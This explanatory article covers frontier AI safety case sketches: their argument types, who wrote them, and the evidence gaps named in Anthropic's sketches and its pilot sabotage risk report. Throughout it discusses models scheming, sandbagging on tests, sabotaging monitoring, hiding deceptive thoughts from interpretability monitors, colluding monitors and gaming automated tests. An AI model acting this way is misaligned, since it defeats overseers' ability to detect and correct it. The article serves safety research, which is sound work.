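# Who writes frontier AI safety case sketches, and which evidence gaps they name

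## What is a safety case sketch, and how does it show that evidence is missing?

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and military equipment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction in the British nuclear industry to 1965. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on an older approach that mainly required companies to follow fixed design rules. Since 2024 researchers have been trying to apply the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the evidence needed for the more dangerous models they expect in future does not exist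 yet, so they write sketches, which are draft safety cases with some of the evidence still to come.

### The definition and its parts

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be convincing, easy to follow and sound, and it must show that the system is safe for one particular use in one particular environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, adopted this definition in August 2024, when it announced a programme of safety case sketches for models more advanced than any that existed at the time.

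The last part of the definition limits the argument to a specific setting. A good case for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers does not apply to the same model once anyone can download and modify it. The argument must also reach a conclusion about safety, which a record of good practice does not provide. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer that lists every test it ran still has no safety case until it explains why the results show that the risk is acceptable. Until then, the reader should presume that the system is unsafe.

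Several of the AI sketches use a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence". A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". An argument links a claim to the other claims or evidence that support it. It may split a broad claim into narrower ones, or replace a claim that can't be checked directly with one that can. Evidence, such as test results, a proof or a survey of experts, supports the lowest-level claims. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint work of AISI and the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of evaluators who, under commercial pressure, pick test tasks that the model happens to do badly.

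A writer who splits a claim must also show that the pieces cover the whole, and one who swaps a claim for another must show that the substitute is fair. The notation has separate boxes for these extra obligations, called side-claims, and much of the evidence missing from AI sketches belongs there. For example, it is much easier to show that a model failed a hacking test than to show that a model which fails the test would also fail in the real world.

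### Sketches, templates, finished cases and risk reports

AISI acknowledged in its 2024 announcement that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models that might escape human control. Anyone who tried would have to assume the results of future experiments, or methods that nobody had invented. Sketch writers make those assumptions and guess at concrete details, because readers can find holes in a detailed argument more easily than in a vague one. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) even leave some evidence boxes in their diagram blank.

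In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a sketch as a best guess at the argument for one particular system, and a template as a rough argument that developers can complete for their own systems. The distinction is small in practice, since a template also contains guesses about what evidence would be enough.

A finished safety case needs much more evidence than a sketch. The Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for evidence, at a minimum, that the system meets every safety requirement or the project has compensated for any it misses, that the requirements were the right ones, that competent people did the work, and that the project has complied with the law. Work on the case starts when the system is only a concept and continues through its years in service, a practice that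 Feakins and colleagues criticise AI work for lacking. Finished cases can still have gaps. A military project may pass a milestone with incomplete safety information, but only under "caveats", and the responsible official has to decide who needs to know about the limits on use, how to enforce them, and whether they create new hazards. A gap in a finished case therefore restricts what people may do with the equipment, while a gap in a sketch restricts nobody because the system it describes is usually hypothetical.

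Risk reports concern real models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one every three to six months under its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For each threat, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risk. A risk report therefore estimates the level of risk, whereas a safety case has to show that a set standard is met. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

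### Four types of argument

Most of the literature on AI safety cases sorts its arguments by a scheme from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which explains the scheme using the example of a robber and a diamond.

- An inability argument holds that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, just as a robber who is still an infant could not walk off with the diamond.
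- A control argument holds that the model could not cause the harm given the restrictions around it, just as a robber in jail cannot reach the diamond.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause the harm but reliably will not, like a capable robber with a firm commitment to the law.
- A deference argument holds that the model is safe because a credible AI adviser vouches for it, as an owner might take a security manager's word that the diamond is safe.

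Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. Inability and control arguments both depend on the model's abilities staying below some threshold, so both should eventually fail. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes this point about models that can manipulate the people around them. Clymer and colleagues also rate individual arguments for practicality, strength and scalability.

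### A worked example

Take an imaginary small model and the claim that it cannot give a novice serious help with a cyberattack. "Serious" needs a meaning first. Goemans and colleagues set the bar at lifting a person without technical expertise to the level of the next tier of attacker, whom they call a cybersecurity apprentice. Nobody can test this by letting novices loose on a real power grid. The developer therefore swaps the claim for one about capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The swap leaves four premises to defend:

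1. The exercises are a fair stand-in for real attacks.
2. Novices with the model's help still score well below apprentices.
3. The tests drew out everything the model can do.
4. The result will still hold after release, when users build new tools around the model.

Every number in the next paragraph is invented.

The developer chooses forty exercises. Thirty novices with only a search engine solve five on average, thirty novices who also have the model solve six, and ten apprentices without the model solve eighteen. Five outside experts compare the exercises with records of past attacks and judge thirty-four of them realistic. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, repeats the tests every month and can withdraw the model within a day. It also runs the model without a human partner, and the model solves four exercises. An engineer then spends a week improving the prompts and giving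 the model better software tools. The score rises to nine and is still rising when the week ends.

The gap between six and eighteen is direct evidence for the premise about novices. The experts' verdict is some evidence that the exercises are realistic, though a measured link between exercise scores and real attacks would be stronger. Monthly testing and the power to withdraw the model partly cover changes after release. The remaining premise, that the tests drew out everything the model can do, has no support. If anything, the results count against it, because one week of work more than doubled the model's score and nobody knows how much further it would have risen. This also weakens the evidence about novices, who used the model as it was before the engineer's improvements. The figure of six may understate what they could do with a better version.

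Elicitation is researchers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. It can fail because the evaluators did not try hard enough, or because the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability in a test. The usual check for both is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on worked solutions and sees whether its score jumps. It would also help if the model had failed exercises far easier than these, because a few more weeks of engineering would then be unlikely to make it dangerous. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* similarly says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold.

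### Four ways to treat a premise

An author with those results can handle the elicitation premise in four ways. The sample wordings below are also invented.

| Treatment | What the author does | Usual sign in the text | Sample wording for the elicitation premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported now | Offers evidence that exists | Test results, a proof, an outside review | "After fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions, the score levelled off at ten." |
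| Research target | Admits the premise lacks support and proposes research on it | A list of open problems | "We will train models to hide a skill and measure how often fine-tuning recovers it." |
| Assumption | Relies on the premise without support and without proposing research | A "we assume" clause | "We assume that the model did its best in the tests." |
| Out of scope | Excludes the question from the argument | A scope statement, or silence | "This case covers misuse by people, not deception by the model." |

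The evidence gap is the same size in the last three rows. The rows differ in what the author tells the reader about the gap and whether anyone has a reason to close it.

Published authors differ on this premise. Clymer and colleagues list several ways fine-tuning could fail to reveal an ability, say that the assumptions behind it are poorly understood, and call for research into when those assumptions hold. Goemans and colleagues split the premise into parts. To address a lack of effort by the evaluators, they point to evidence that a developer could gather with existing methods, such as fine-tuning results and an independent review of the test transcripts. They offer fine-tuning against sandbagging too, but add that sandbagging matters less in a case strictly about misuse. They then state that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important ways elicitation can fail, and leave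 that "as an assumption unsupported by evidence". Since these three treatments appear within a page or two, a fair comparison has to work premise by premise rather than give each document a single label.

The signs in the table are not always reliable, and the word "assumption" is the least reliable. In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues list three "key assumptions", including that human judges reliably reward correct answers, but they propose research bearing on all three, so these are research targets. They also think it "reasonable to assume" that their hypothetical system, only slightly more capable than humans, could not manipulate its own training process. For that system, they offer neither evidence nor a research plan, so this is an assumption in the full sense. Other assumptions are unsupported but leave no evidence missing. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional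 and novel ones without showing that the division is complete, but every attack is one or the other by definition.

Readers need to take the same care with diagrams. Goal structuring notation, a common alternative to claims, arguments, evidence, has one symbol for an undeveloped argument and another for an assumption, which Astah's *Model Elements in GSN* defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". According to Adelard, a safety consultancy, an explicit assumption may mean either that the author is uncertain or that another party is dealing with the matter, in which case it is closer to out of scope.

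Deciding how much evidence makes a premise "supported now" also takes judgement. These diagrams treat claims as either true or false, though the cyber template and the debate sketch both concede that probabilities would be better. A template also contains no results, so the sensible reading is that a template treats a premise as supported when it names evidence a developer could collect with existing methods, and as a research target when the method has yet to be invented. If an author names a defeater but leaves it unanswered, the premise becomes a research target only if the author also proposes work on it.

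Silence is the hardest sign to interpret, because a reader can notice a missing premise only by knowing from elsewhere that the argument needs it. Usually another author dealing with the same hazard has stated it. Sometimes a companion text supplies the missing scope statement. For example, in the post announcing the cyber template, AISI listed a developer's safety culture and staff training among the things a full case would add. Where no such text exists, silence counts as out of scope, but the reason for it remains unknown. The author may have overlooked the premise, thought the hazard negligible, or had grounds to keep the answer confidential.

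## Who has written the sketches?

Most of the best-known sketches come from a small, closely connected group of people at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a few nonprofits, a few AI developers and some universities. Clymer and colleagues began the current run of work in March 2024. Three of the four authors were at universities, and the fourth was at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. In October 2024, five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, published *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Feakins and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, both international documents, rely on these two papers to define a safety case. The nine authors therefore helped define the term for governments and companies, although none listed a government or company as an employer.

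AISI announced its own programme in August 2024, between the two papers. It named Apollo Research as a partner for tests that look inside a model, Redwood Research for AI control, and GovAI for types of evidence, and mentioned two frontier developers without naming them. Papers with the named partners soon followed. Apollo led the first, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), a long report with sixteen authors. It covers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. GovAI and AISI published the cyber template twelve days later. Staff at AISI and Redwood produced *A sketch of an AI control safety case* in January 2025. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote that sketch, was also first author on *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). AISI's debate sketch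 came out in the same month as the misuse paper.

The developers published separately. Roger Grosse posted three sketches on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in late 2024, and the forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* notes their many disclaimers. Grosse was not presenting an official plan or speaking for the company, and he wrote that none of the three "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". Google DeepMind published a scheming inability case in 2025. That October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed a model that Anthropic had already released. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026.

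Two papers from 2026 come from outside this group. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Lee, Zhu and colleagues, offers templates from Data61, part of the Australian government's research agency CSIRO. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticise the earlier sketches and build an alternative.

| Date | Document | Authors' affiliations at the time | Risk | System | Stated purpose |
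|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Clymer and colleagues, *Safety Cases* | 4: Columbia, Harvard, Cambridge, Center for AI Policy | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Hypothetical | Show developers how to justify safety, and regulators how to judge it |
| October 2024 | Buhl and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI* | 5: GovAI | Catastrophic risks | Hypothetical, resembling models of the time | Explain how companies and regulators could use safety cases |
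| 31 October 2024 | Balesni and colleagues | 16: Apollo (10), AISI, METR, Redwood, UC Berkeley with Truthful AI, independent (2) | Scheming | Hypothetical | Start a discussion of what evidence each assumption needs |
| 12 November 2024 | Goemans and colleagues, cyber template | 7: AISI (4), GovAI (3) | Cyberattacks | Hypothetical | Proof of concept |
| Late 2024 | Grosse's three sketches | 1: Anthropic | Sabotage by a model | Hypothetical | Offer candidate arguments |
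| January 2025 | Control sketch | AISI and Redwood | An AI agent working against its developer | Hypothetical | Show how to argue that restrictions would hold |
| May 2025 | Buhl and colleagues, debate sketch | 4: AISI, one also at GovAI and one also at New York University | Sabotage of AI research | Hypothetical | Find the research that the argument still needs |
| May 2025 | Clymer and colleagues, misuse safeguards | 6: AISI (3), Redwood, MATS, MIT | Large-scale harm by novices | Hypothetical | Connect tests of safeguards to decisions |
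| 2025 | Google DeepMind's scheming inability case | Google DeepMind | Scheming | Existing models | Argue from tests that models cannot yet scheme dangerously |
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues, pilot risk report | 4: Anthropic | Sabotage by a model | Claude Opus 4 | Practise for a future obligation |
| January 2026 | Lee and colleagues | 7: Data61 (6), University of Ottawa | AI risks in general | A government system for evaluating tenders | Provide reusable templates |
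| March 2026 | Feakins and colleagues | 3: York | Deceptive models; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Hypothetical | Bring in methods from safety engineering |
| 2026 | Anthropic's regular risk reports | Anthropic | Several threats | Claude models | Estimate the remaining risk and weigh it against benefits |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's guidelines | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour during training | OpenAI's own training runs | Say what a safety case for training should include |

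Most of the sketches written up to mid-2025 concern hypothetical systems, which give an author more freedom. Developers wrote nearly all the later work on real frontier models. Bowman (2025) says in the summary of a talk on the pilot report, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that working with real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

### Counting the authors

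The table gives author counts for ten of the documents. These counts add up to 57, with a person who signed two documents counted twice.

| Type of institution | Author places |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 23 |
| AISI | 10 |
| Universities | 8 |
| Data61 | 6 |
| Developers (all Anthropic) | 5 |
| Two types at once | 3 |
| Independent | 2 |

Twelve of the nonprofits' 23 places are on the scheming report, so their lead depends heavily on it. Without it they would have eleven, against nine for AISI and eight for universities. The developers' total is a poor measure of their effort. Only four people signed Anthropic's pilot report, but according to the summary of Bowman's talk, the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

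The 57 author places belong to 49 people. Joshua Clymer and Marie Davidsen Buhl each have three, while Tomek Korbak, Benjamin Hilton, Geoffrey Irving and Jonas Schuett each have two. Korbak was also first author on the control sketch. Several of these people changed employers. Clymer was at Columbia in March 2024, at the nonprofit evaluator METR by that autumn and at Redwood by May 2025. Buhl wrote for GovAI in 2024 and for both GovAI and AISI in 2025. The cyber template lists Buhl under GovAI, but AISI's web page for the template credits only Buhl and the four AISI authors, leaving out the other two GovAI authors.

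Six of the ten documents have authors from more than one type of institution. AISI staff worked on four, all of which also have an author affiliated with a nonprofit. AISI and the nonprofits therefore did much of their writing together, which limits how well these documents can show differences between their views of the evidence.

Judging by the names on the documents, developers are more separate. Nobody from outside Anthropic signed either of its documents, and no developer's name appears on the other eight. AISI's two unnamed developers may have contributed in private. For sensitive collaborations, AISI planned to let people with different kinds of expertise inspect the work and to publish only the parts suited to a wider audience.

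Some of the writers have also moved between these groups. Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI, and the debate sketch builds on his 2018 proposal for training AI by debate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scheming report's two independent authors, had left OpenAI earlier in the year the report came out.

### AISI

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its core funding comes from taxpayers. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The 2024 papers use the old name, and those from May 2025 use the new one. AISI continued to work on AI systems that escape human control after the name change. Its debate sketch, published three months later, deals with an AI agent that might sabotage research inside the company that built it.

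In this field, AISI acts more like a research coordinator than a regulator. When it announced the programme, it said it wanted to be a hub for research on sketches and hoped to publish work that companies, academics and civil society could inspect and build on. It expected the sketches to show where research was missing and help set priorities, so their audience is researchers as much as developers.

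AISI can also pay for some of that research. In his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate sketch, describes a new alignment team that both works towards safety cases and funds alignment research. (Alignment is the work of making a model's aims match its developer's.) The team can therefore fund research to provide evidence that its own sketches lack.

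AISI does not use the sketches to impose rules. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), it said it wanted to work with developers on best practice that might later inform formal technical standards, and was not seeking to mandate requirements. The Prime Minister had committed in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

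### The developers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build and sell frontier models, and their money comes from customers, investors and, in Google DeepMind's case, a parent company. They write their documents to inform decisions about their own products. Their intended readers include their managers and reviewers as well as the public.

Anthropic's pilot report is roughly the "affirmative case" about misaligned goals that the company's policy at the time required once a model passed a certain capability threshold. No Anthropic model had reached the threshold, but Bowman and colleagues wrote the report partly to find weaknesses in the company's safety strategy and partly to test the review process. An internal team and METR each reviewed drafts, saw evidence omitted from the published report, and wrote a public assessment.

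The pilot is deliberately called a risk report because it does not argue that the company had met a level of risk set in advance. Bowman nevertheless called it the "first misalignment safety case" in the title of a later talk. The choice of label affects any count of who has written a finished case. By its own account the pilot does not qualify, though it examines a real model in much more detail than the sketches could.

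Anthropic has since made risk reports a regular requirement. Version 3.4 of its policy, in force from July 2026, has sections on publication and redactions, the choice of external reviewers, and the access those reviewers receive.

OpenAI's guidelines are less developed. OpenAI says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines are instructions for writing a case, so they are closer to the templates than to the finished reports.

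OpenAI's training safety guidelines are also unusually specific about who does the writing. According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another member of staff must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders from research and safety then review the case with the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run. These reviewers all work for OpenAI, although the company also invited outside comments.

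### The nonprofits and their funders

The nonprofits do different work. GovAI studies how governments and companies should manage AI. Its 2024 paper ends by recommending that developers start producing and sharing safety cases, and that governments support research and consider using the cases to check compliance with future rules. Apollo tests models for deception and scheming. Redwood works on the restrictions that control arguments rely on. METR measures what models can do, and MATS trains new alignment researchers.

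The sketches mostly address developers. Clymer and colleagues describe their misuse method as practical for companies and include versions that need less effort. Balesni and colleagues also want developers to use their arguments, but spend more time on what researchers would have to establish first. *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research's announcement of Balesni and colleagues' report, lists AISI, METR, Redwood and UC Berkeley as collaborators. METR was therefore connected to one of the early sketches a year before it reviewed Anthropic's pilot.

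Several of these organisations share a major donor. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, distributes much of the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and has made grants to GovAI, Apollo, Redwood and MATS. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Anthropic's pilot report with three co-authors, co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped to run it before joining Anthropic. Authors at different organisations may therefore be less independent in their funding and ideas than their affiliations suggest.

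### The universities

University authors fall into two groups with little in common. The three on the 2024 *Safety Cases* paper wrote about catastrophic AI risk and addressed companies and regulators. The three York authors come from law and from safety assurance, the engineering discipline that develops safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. They belong to a doctoral training centre with UKRI, the UK's public research funder, in its name. They mainly address the people who wrote the earlier sketches, including the first group, and call their work "alignment safety cases".

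York's researchers don't all agree on how much their discipline can offer. Austin Long, a PhD student in York's safety assurance community, argues on the forum LessWrong that nobody knows how to apply the established methods to a highly capable AI. Long writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that engineers who try soon run into unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work.

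City St George's, University of London, has had a less visible influence through Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer there who led earlier work on safety case templates for autonomous vehicles. Goemans and colleagues say that those templates influenced the structure of their cyber template. They also cite a paper by Bloomfield and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, on using simpler systems to oversee and safeguard AI. They treat that paper as background because safety cases are not its main subject.

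### Where the authors are

Nearly all the authors work at institutions in the UK or the US. GovAI's 2024 paper limits its discussion to the US, the UK and the EU, partly because its authors knew those places best.

Data61 is the clearest example of a government body outside the UK publishing in this area. Its templates are meant to cover frontier AI, and Lee and colleagues describe tools that would let developers write cases, government bodies or accredited outsiders check them, and oversight bodies keep a register. But their worked example is software for evaluating bids for government contracts. The system is real and raises a real safety question, but the example is very different from a sketch about a model that might help build a weapon or deceive its developer.

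None of the documents in the table comes from a Chinese developer or institute. But they are all in English and many cite one another, so they are weak evidence about what researchers in China have written.

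## Which gaps do Anthropic and OpenAI name?

Anthropic has named specific gaps in its own arguments since 2024, first in hypothetical sketches and later in reports on real models. OpenAI followed in September 2026 with guidelines for safety cases about training. The guidelines mostly list safeguards and records a developer should have, and give less detail on how good these need to be.

### The interpretability sketch

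*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) concerns models at AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), a tier in Anthropic's safety policy at the time. A model at this level might help someone cause a catastrophe with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, copy itself and keep running in the real world, or do AI research on its own. Its developer could no longer rely on an inability argument. Good test results would not be enough to show that the model is safe either, because it might sabotage the tests or the monitoring.

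The control sketch allows for the possibility that the model is a deceptive agent, and is based on limiting the harm it could do through restricted use and monitoring by weaker but trusted models. The interpretability sketch is based on evidence from the model's internal activity, and the incentives sketch on what training rewarded. Grosse wrote parts of the sketches as if the experiments had already been run, so a hasty reader could mistake those parts for real results.

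Interpretability is the study of how a model works inside. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers search these for features, which are recurring patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or an intention. The usual method is dictionary learning, often with a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder that breaks the activations down into many separate patterns. Grosse's idea is to find the features that go with deception and harmful planning, and to watch them while the model works. The argument needs five main premises:

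1. Researchers can find the right features. Features "of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never appear in ordinary use. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are a problem only in some contexts.
2. The developer watches these features wherever people use the model, inside the company or outside it. If high-concern features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
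3. The model can't behave well in tests and differently in real use without getting caught. Researchers check this by steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening a feature, to see whether the model's behaviour depends on its believing that it is in a test.
4. The model can't hide from the monitoring by changing its own activations.
5. The method as a whole catches misaligned models. To check, a red team deliberately builds a model with a hidden flaw and tries to get it past the tests. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

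Grosse acknowledges that reliable high-concern features are hard to identify, and that a feature may not separate harmful contexts from harmless ones. Grosse also says the model organisms may not resemble a model that went wrong by accident.

Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, asked how anyone would find the high-concern features in the first place. Dictionary learning generally finds only patterns that occur in the data it receives. If a feature almost never activates in ordinary use, ordinary use gives researchers almost nothing to learn it from. They would have to provoke the dangerous thoughts in some artificial setting, and Goldowsky-Dill went through the options:

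- Researchers could learn the features from the base model, meaning the model before safety training, and hope that they carry over.
- They could show the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, and record its activations as it reads.
- They could instruct the model to behave badly. This probably can't be enough, because a safe model should refuse to do something catastrophic even on instruction.
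- They could perturb the activations directly until the model misbehaves, a technique that has already exposed models with deliberately planted triggers.

All of these depend on transfer, meaning that a feature found in the artificial setting also activates when the model plans real harm in real use. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers might collect enough evidence to consider transfer likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. Medium-concern features are easier. For example, researchers could check whether the deception feature that activates when a model lies harmlessly as a shady car salesman also activates when it vouches for code with a hidden backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill also suggested working through concrete cases, such as a monitoring model that colludes with the model it is supposed to watch.

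A reply on the sketch's behalf agreed that finding these features was an open problem and might be impossible. It added that single features might never be specific enough, but that a rule could combine several. For example, the alarm might go off only if the model intends a harmful plan and is not attributing the thought to a fictional character.

The sketch's threshold for withdrawing a model shows why a combined rule might be necessary. Suppose "a handful" means five and the model has 100 million conversations (both numbers are invented). The developer can then tolerate at most one false alarm in every 20 million conversations. Novelists often ask for villains' plans, so a feature that responds to fictional villains would produce enough false alarms to force the developer to withdraw a safe model within hours. A less sensitive feature would avoid this, but might also miss a real plan.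 Monitoring also depends on people to read the flagged sessions, recognise the dangerous ones and act before the harm is done.

The premise about hidden activations has even less support. Grosse's precautions include never training a model on the features that the safety case relies on, because a model rewarded for keeping a feature inactive could learn to hide the corresponding thought. Without such training, Grosse considers it implausible that a model could work out how to alter its own activations. Grosse admits in a note that a real safety case would need to justify this, and that "we don't have a clear picture of what this justification would look like". Grosse names this gap but proposes no research on it, so the premise is an assumption.

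In the forum discussion under *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a commenter suggested an experiment that researchers could have run at the time. Anthropic already knew which feature in Claude corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, so researchers could ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating that feature as little as possible, and see whether larger models are better at this. They could also train models to alter their activations and measure how quickly the models learn. If a model failed, a later one might still succeed, but a trend across model sizes would give a developer some warning.

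The sketch also has a statistical problem, because it validates its detection method on only three model organisms. A method that misses one misaligned model in three would still catch all three organisms about 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ is 8/27. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in twenty, the method would have to catch 59 organisms in a row. Even then, the calculation holds only if the organisms are a random sample of the ways a model might go wrong, which nobody has shown. Goldowsky-Dill thought that researchers could make organisms by poisoning training data, but that realistic schemers would be difficult to make. Developers might instead catch the first model that really schemes against them and study that, which Goldowsky-Dill called "a risky game to be playing". The reply took no position on where the organisms would come from.

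### The incentives sketch

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training pushes the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Grosse asks whether this process rewards strategic deception. If it doesn't, deception is unlikely to become the model's main strategy.

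To find out, researchers give the model a secret scratchpad to reason in before it answers. The reward model never sees the scratchpad, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to keep deceptive thoughts out of it. Researchers sort the samples by whether the scratchpad contains deceptive reasoning and compare the average rewards. They also measure whether deception becomes more common during training, and whether any cluster of similar deceptive samples gets higher rewards than the non-deceptive ones.

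An average over all samples can hide a problem in one cluster. In another invented example, 90 of 100 deceptive samples score 0.6 each. The other ten, from programming tasks where the model tricked the automatic tests, score 0.9 each, so the deceptive average is 0.63. If honest samples average 0.7, deception seems to score worse. But if honest answers to those same programming tasks score only 0.5, training is teaching the model to cheat at programming.

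The sketch acknowledges three weaknesses. The scratchpad may not show everything that happens inside the model, the model may behave differently in real use than in training, and the argument relies on assumptions about the pretrained model that need their own justification. The last weakness matters because a model that was already scheming before this training might continue even if the training gave it no reason to start.

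The sketch's weakest point is its reliance on the scratchpad. A model that deceives without writing it down would be counted as honest, so researchers could be comparing two groups of deceptive models and conclude that deception doesn't raise scores. The sketch must also assume that wherever unwritten deception raises scores, written deception does too. Researchers could test this on tasks that a model can game by reasoning about its own training. They would train some models to reason deceptively in the scratchpad and leave others without this training. If the deceptive models scored higher, written deception would at least be a usable indicator on tasks like these.

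Grosse conceded that none of the three sketches fully succeeds, and considered a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world probably infeasible. The sketches were planning exercises meant to help identify research priorities, so their admissions are more useful than their conclusions. However, the admission about the self-hacking premise came without a research plan.

### The first report on a real model

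The same commenter on Grosse's sketches expected developers to put off safety cases this detailed until they were almost training human-level AI, then write them hurriedly and keep them private. Anthropic published its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 less than a year after the sketches, sooner than the commenter expected.

The pilot covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions a misaligned model takes on its own initiative. Bowman and colleagues chose this category because, unlike problems such as made-up facts, it could become hard to manage unless developers prepare well in advance. They found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that such actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

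Bowman and colleagues based this conclusion mainly on two general findings. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They then considered the formal and informal safeguards around the model. Because they did not think the general findings were enough, they also analysed the most important pathways to harm one at a time. The 60-page report covers nine representative pathways, according to the summary of Bowman's talk.

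One of these routes involves Anthropic's own research, and the company returned to it in follow-up work on its Alignment Science Blog. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to produce training data, write research code, monitor AI agents and assess the alignment of newly trained models. A misaligned Claude could insert bugs into the code or design misleading experiments, making the next generation of models less safe. This complicates a safety case because some of the evidence about a new model may come from an older model that nobody has fully verified.

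Bowman and colleagues found several pathways with similar, low levels of risk. Closing any one of them would leave most of the total risk in place, so better general evidence about the model's goals would be worth more than another safeguard on a single pathway.

### Why three separate arguments did not work

The report relies on a few dozen small claims that together support its conclusion. A natural plan for such a report is to build three independent arguments, from capability, alignment and control, each strong enough to support the conclusion if the others failed. Bowman says that this plan did not work for today's models.

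The capability argument had already weakened. Bowman says that current models can "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them, so a claim about what Opus 4 can't do has to include the monitoring around it, and then it overlaps with the control argument. Moderate confidence in alignment is well short of what a safety case would need if it rested on alignment alone. Grosse's sketches had each explored one line of argument on its own, which is a sensible way to find research problems but a poor guide to how the finished report would look.

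The pillars are also less independent than they seem, so treating them as independent can understate the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that it is capable of serious sabotage, and a 10% chance that the safeguards miss the attempt. Multiplying these invented figures gives one chance in 1,000. But if the model has dangerous goals that the developer's tests failed to find, it is probably good at concealment. That could raise the other two probabilities to 50% each and the total to one in 40, which is 25 times higher. A report made of many small claims has the same problem, although it gives reviewers smaller pieces to check.

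*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, discusses the problem of combining evidence. Sketch writers tend to produce tight logical arguments, while the real evidence is fuzzy and has to add up gradually. The author praises Anthropic for indicating roughly how strong each piece of evidence is, but sees plenty of room to disagree. The author also doubts that such an imprecise process could give much confidence in a model that might be trying to manipulate the report's results. This weakness is tolerable for Opus 4, whose abilities are limited, but serious for a model that could plausibly carry out complex sabotage unnoticed.

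The post also notes that Anthropic reached its conclusion in the pilot without interpretability methods. One of Grosse's three sketches, which relied on them, therefore contributed nothing to the first real case, and its open problem about high-concern features remained unsolved.

### What the reviewers disputed

METR and Anthropic's internal stress-testing team both agreed with the pilot's estimate of the risk, but doubted some of the arguments and evidence and suggested improvements for later reports. Their agreement is good evidence that the conclusion was reasonable, because they had also seen the unpublished evidence. It is weaker evidence for the published argument, since they may have agreed partly because of material that other readers can't see.

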